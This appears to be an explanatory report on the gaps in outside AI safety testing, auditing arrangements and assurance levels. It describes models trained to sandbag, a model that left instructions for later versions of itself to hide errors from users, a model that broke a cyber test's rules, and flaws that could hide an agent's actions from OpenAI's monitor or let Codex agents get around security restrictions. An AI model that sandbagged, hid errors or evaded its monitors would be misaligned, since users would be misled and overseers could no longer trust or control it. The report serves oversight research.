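Training was much better at removing the underperformance than at detecting it. Training on a single correct demonstration of a test task restored both sandbaggers' full performance. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so the auditors could not treat an improvement as proof of sandbagging. This limitation hardly matters for a safety test, because the tester mainly wants to know how well the model can perform.

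A tester who wants to use this method on a closed model needs fine-tuning access and a correct worked answer to the dangerous task, because demonstrations from tasks on which the models were not sandbagging did not work. Producing such an answer is manageable for a virology question but harder for a long attack on a simulated network, where someone first has to complete the whole attack successfully. Taylor and colleagues also warn that models with planted passwords may be easier to restore to full performance than a model whose underperformance was not deliberately trained in. Both sandbagging models came from the same downloadable model, and all the tests had clear right answers.

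### Changes after the test

The model that people use may soon differ from the one that passed the tests. Its parameters can stay the same while the developer adds a tool, relaxes a filter or sends some users' requests to another model. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. Results can become outdated quickly, as they did when GPT-5.5's score on SecureBio's refusal test fell, although we can't tell from the score alone what had changed.

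A company may also have riskier versions of a model than the one it submits for testing. Developers keep internal research models, previews for partners and versions trained for particular customers. Testers who examined Claude Fable 5's filters, for example, would have learned little about the protections on Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the same model.

Testers can limit this problem by stating in their report the exact configuration they tested and which changes would mean the conclusions no longer apply. The developer then has to tell the tester about such changes. Auditors with enough access can also check for changes themselves by comparing statistical patterns in the outputs of the tested and released models.

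### Combinations of models, accounts and tools

Testing each part of a system separately does not show that the parts are safe together. Someone could ask a well-protected model for the difficult but innocent-looking steps of a project, and a downloadable model for the steps the first would refuse. They could also spread requests over several accounts or pass the answers to specialised biology software. Brundage and colleagues note that a model may refuse a harmful request in one chat and still contribute to the same harm in another.

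A developer that monitors activity across accounts may notice a project split among its own users, but it cannot see what they ask another company's model. Most published release tests give the attacker one model at a time. A more realistic test would give one group of red-teamers the new protected model, a strong downloadable model and the usual specialist software, and give a second group everything except the new model. The difference in their progress would show how much the new model added.

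### Stolen and downloadable models

Someone who steals a model's parameters can run it without the developer's filters, account bans and monitoring, and can train away its refusals. Test results from a helpful-only version best indicate what the thief would have. Brundage and colleagues say at least two leading AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen, and they think there are probably many cases the public does not know about.

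A release test usually covers the product but not how securely the company stores the model's parameters. Checking that requires a separate security audit. Attackers also target testers. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had not reached sensitive information.

Anyone can retrain a downloadable model without having to steal it first. OpenAI tested this risk by trying to train gpt-oss to be dangerous, and METR made 17 recommendations about the experiment in a deliberately narrow review. Even a very good experiment of this kind covers only the training methods known at the time, and someone may invent a better one after release.

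### Threats nobody thought to test

Testers can only write tests for dangers they have imagined. During GPT-5.6 Sol's training, OpenAI found that the model had begun leaving instructions for later versions of itself to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Virology questions would not reveal this behavior, and a cyber range probably wouldn't either.

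Open-ended probing and letting testers choose what to investigate both help a little. Reports of incidents and near-misses help more, because other companies can then test for a problem that surprised one of them. All of these shorten the time between the first sign of a danger and the first test for it, but none of them covers a danger that has shown no sign yet.

### Harm before release

Testing a model shortly before release is too late to address some risks. METR therefore argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that testing before release is not an adequate framework for managing AI risk. Staff may use a new model for months before the public does, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Thieves can steal the model as soon as it exists, and AI agents can do damage during training or testing.

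The attack on Hugging Face was one such case, because it happened during an internal test. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general described the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The figure of 80 is an allegation in a lawsuit, and ITPro does not say how serious the other 79 incidents were.

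Outside testing can cause harm as well as detect it, as OpenAI found at two of its testing partners. The remedies have to start earlier, with tests of checkpoints during training, limits on what staff can let a new model do, and monitoring of the agents a company runs internally.

### Does outside testing give false assurance?

Critics worry that a respected group's name in a system card makes people more confident than the test justifies. Few readers will check what the group was allowed to see. METR warned readers not to treat its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as robust oversight, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 although Apollo had declined to assess it formally.

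A favourable finding can be weaker than it seems. In July 2026 Apollo found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming (secretly pursuing aims of its own) than the comparison models. Later that month, Sol broke the rules of one of UK AISI's cyber tests. Apollo's finding may still be correct, because it compares Sol with other models and does not establish that any of them is safe. But a long series of such comparisons could allow risk to grow. If each of ten successive models were 10% riskier than the one before, no single increase might look substantial, yet the tenth model would be about 2.6 times as risky as the one that preceded the series (1.1^10 ≈ 2.6).

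Outside testers still find faults that the developer has missed. OpenAI says they protect against "self-confirmation". In July and August 2026, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. In three weeks they found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitor, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They also found a possible way for Codex agents to get around security restrictions. Earlier in the year, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. Before that, the American testing centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

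The OpenAI pilot also partly supports the critics. The company said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not disclose what OpenAI had removed from it.

The reply makes the stronger case on whether to do the tests, because testers found specific faults and developers fixed at least some of them. The critics are right that a clean result is only as informative as the search was thorough. A company uses outside testers well when it fixes the faults they find. If it mainly advertises their involvement, readers should ask what the testers were unable to examine.

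### Retesting and monitoring

Brundage and colleagues suggest checking things more often the faster they change. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters, such as how a company makes safety decisions, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a review, and software would continually monitor the model's behaviour and settings for changes. An audit's conclusions would lapse automatically when an important assumption stopped being true.

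Retesting works well when the original tests failed to draw out a model's full abilities, since testers can apply a better harness to an old model. It does little to stop a model from recognizing that it is being tested if the tests stay the same. Monitoring real use avoids that problem because nothing is staged. It can also reveal kinds of misuse that nobody predicted, but usually only after someone has tried them, and it does not cover stolen or downloaded copies of the model.

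### Assessors inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI signed its first agreements with four organisations on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the terms.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
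| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is agreed only in principle |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
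| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, including evidence for a conclusion, but it may not do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo may speak only to employees OpenAI has selected, although it can suggest names, UA.News reported.

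It is doubtful that this honours Altman's pledge. thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that the projects are short and that the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal chat and will not check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Three former OpenAI safety researchers also saw the agreements as a retreat. OpenAI presents them as a first phase, so the follow-up projects will be a better guide to its intentions.

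#### Anthropic's arrangement

Anthropic went further with one assessor, METR. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without prior approval. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. METR still cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture.

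METR has the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that six people cannot examine everything at a company like Anthropic. He compared them with the large teams of resident examiners at big banks, but still preferred the arrangement to having none. METR has since published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on misalignment in high-stakes settings and on automated research.

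#### Coverage of biological and cyber misuse

OpenAI's four agreements hardly cover misuse by customers. They concern how models behave during training and inside the company, not whether a user could get help with a pathogen or a network attack. Some of the work is still relevant to cyber security, because an agent that evades OpenAI's monitoring could attack someone else's systems.

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, but according to NDTV, SecureBio is in the lowest tier of reviewers and needs approval to publish. Anthropic is also working on an agreement with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, that would include adversarial testing. It is unclear whether that testing will cover cyber misuse.

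| Arrangement | Gaps it narrows | Gaps it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Retesting | Weak elicitation; changes after testing | Test recognition; harm before release |
| Monitoring in use | Test recognition; unforeseen threats; projects split among one company's accounts | Stolen and downloaded copies; use of other companies' models |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Test recognition and sandbagging; harm during development | Biological and cyber misuse by customers; changes after the projects end |
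| METR at Anthropic | Harm during development; some unforeseen threats | Whatever six people have no time to examine |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Mistakes in the company's reasoning about biological and chemical risks | Dangers that the company's own evidence does not reveal |

### Assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to express how much confidence an audit justifies. Charnock and colleagues' access levels describe what a tester receives when testing one model, whereas audits at the higher assurance levels cover a whole company, including its unreleased models, computing hardware and decision-making. The costs and dates below are rough estimates from January 2026.

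| Level | Length and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Cost and readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access and some internal information | Dangers that standard tests bring out; basic safeguard failures | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000; possible now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal documents, staff interviews | Careless practice; selective reporting; some changes after testing | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more; early to mid-2026 |
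| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year; perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year; perhaps late 2027 |

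The researchers recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Some of them work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, and would benefit from more demand for audits. Even so, they openly acknowledge the limits of the lower levels. At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of what the company says without verifying it.

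By these criteria, most testing before release is at or below AAL-1. METR's work at Anthropic has some features of AAL-2 and exceeds that level in depth of access. It falls short of AAL-3, which requires several accredited auditors, white-box access to every model and payment from someone other than the company. OpenAI's pilots are deep in places, but each covers only a small part of the company.

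Audits at every level are meant to cover misuse, including cyberattacks, so a company could ask for one that focused on biology or cyber security. Higher-level audits would help most with changes after testing, harm during development and poor protection of a model's parameters. They would help less with misuse that combines several companies' models, because each audit examines one company. An AAL-3 audit could also miss a flaw that the whole industry has missed.
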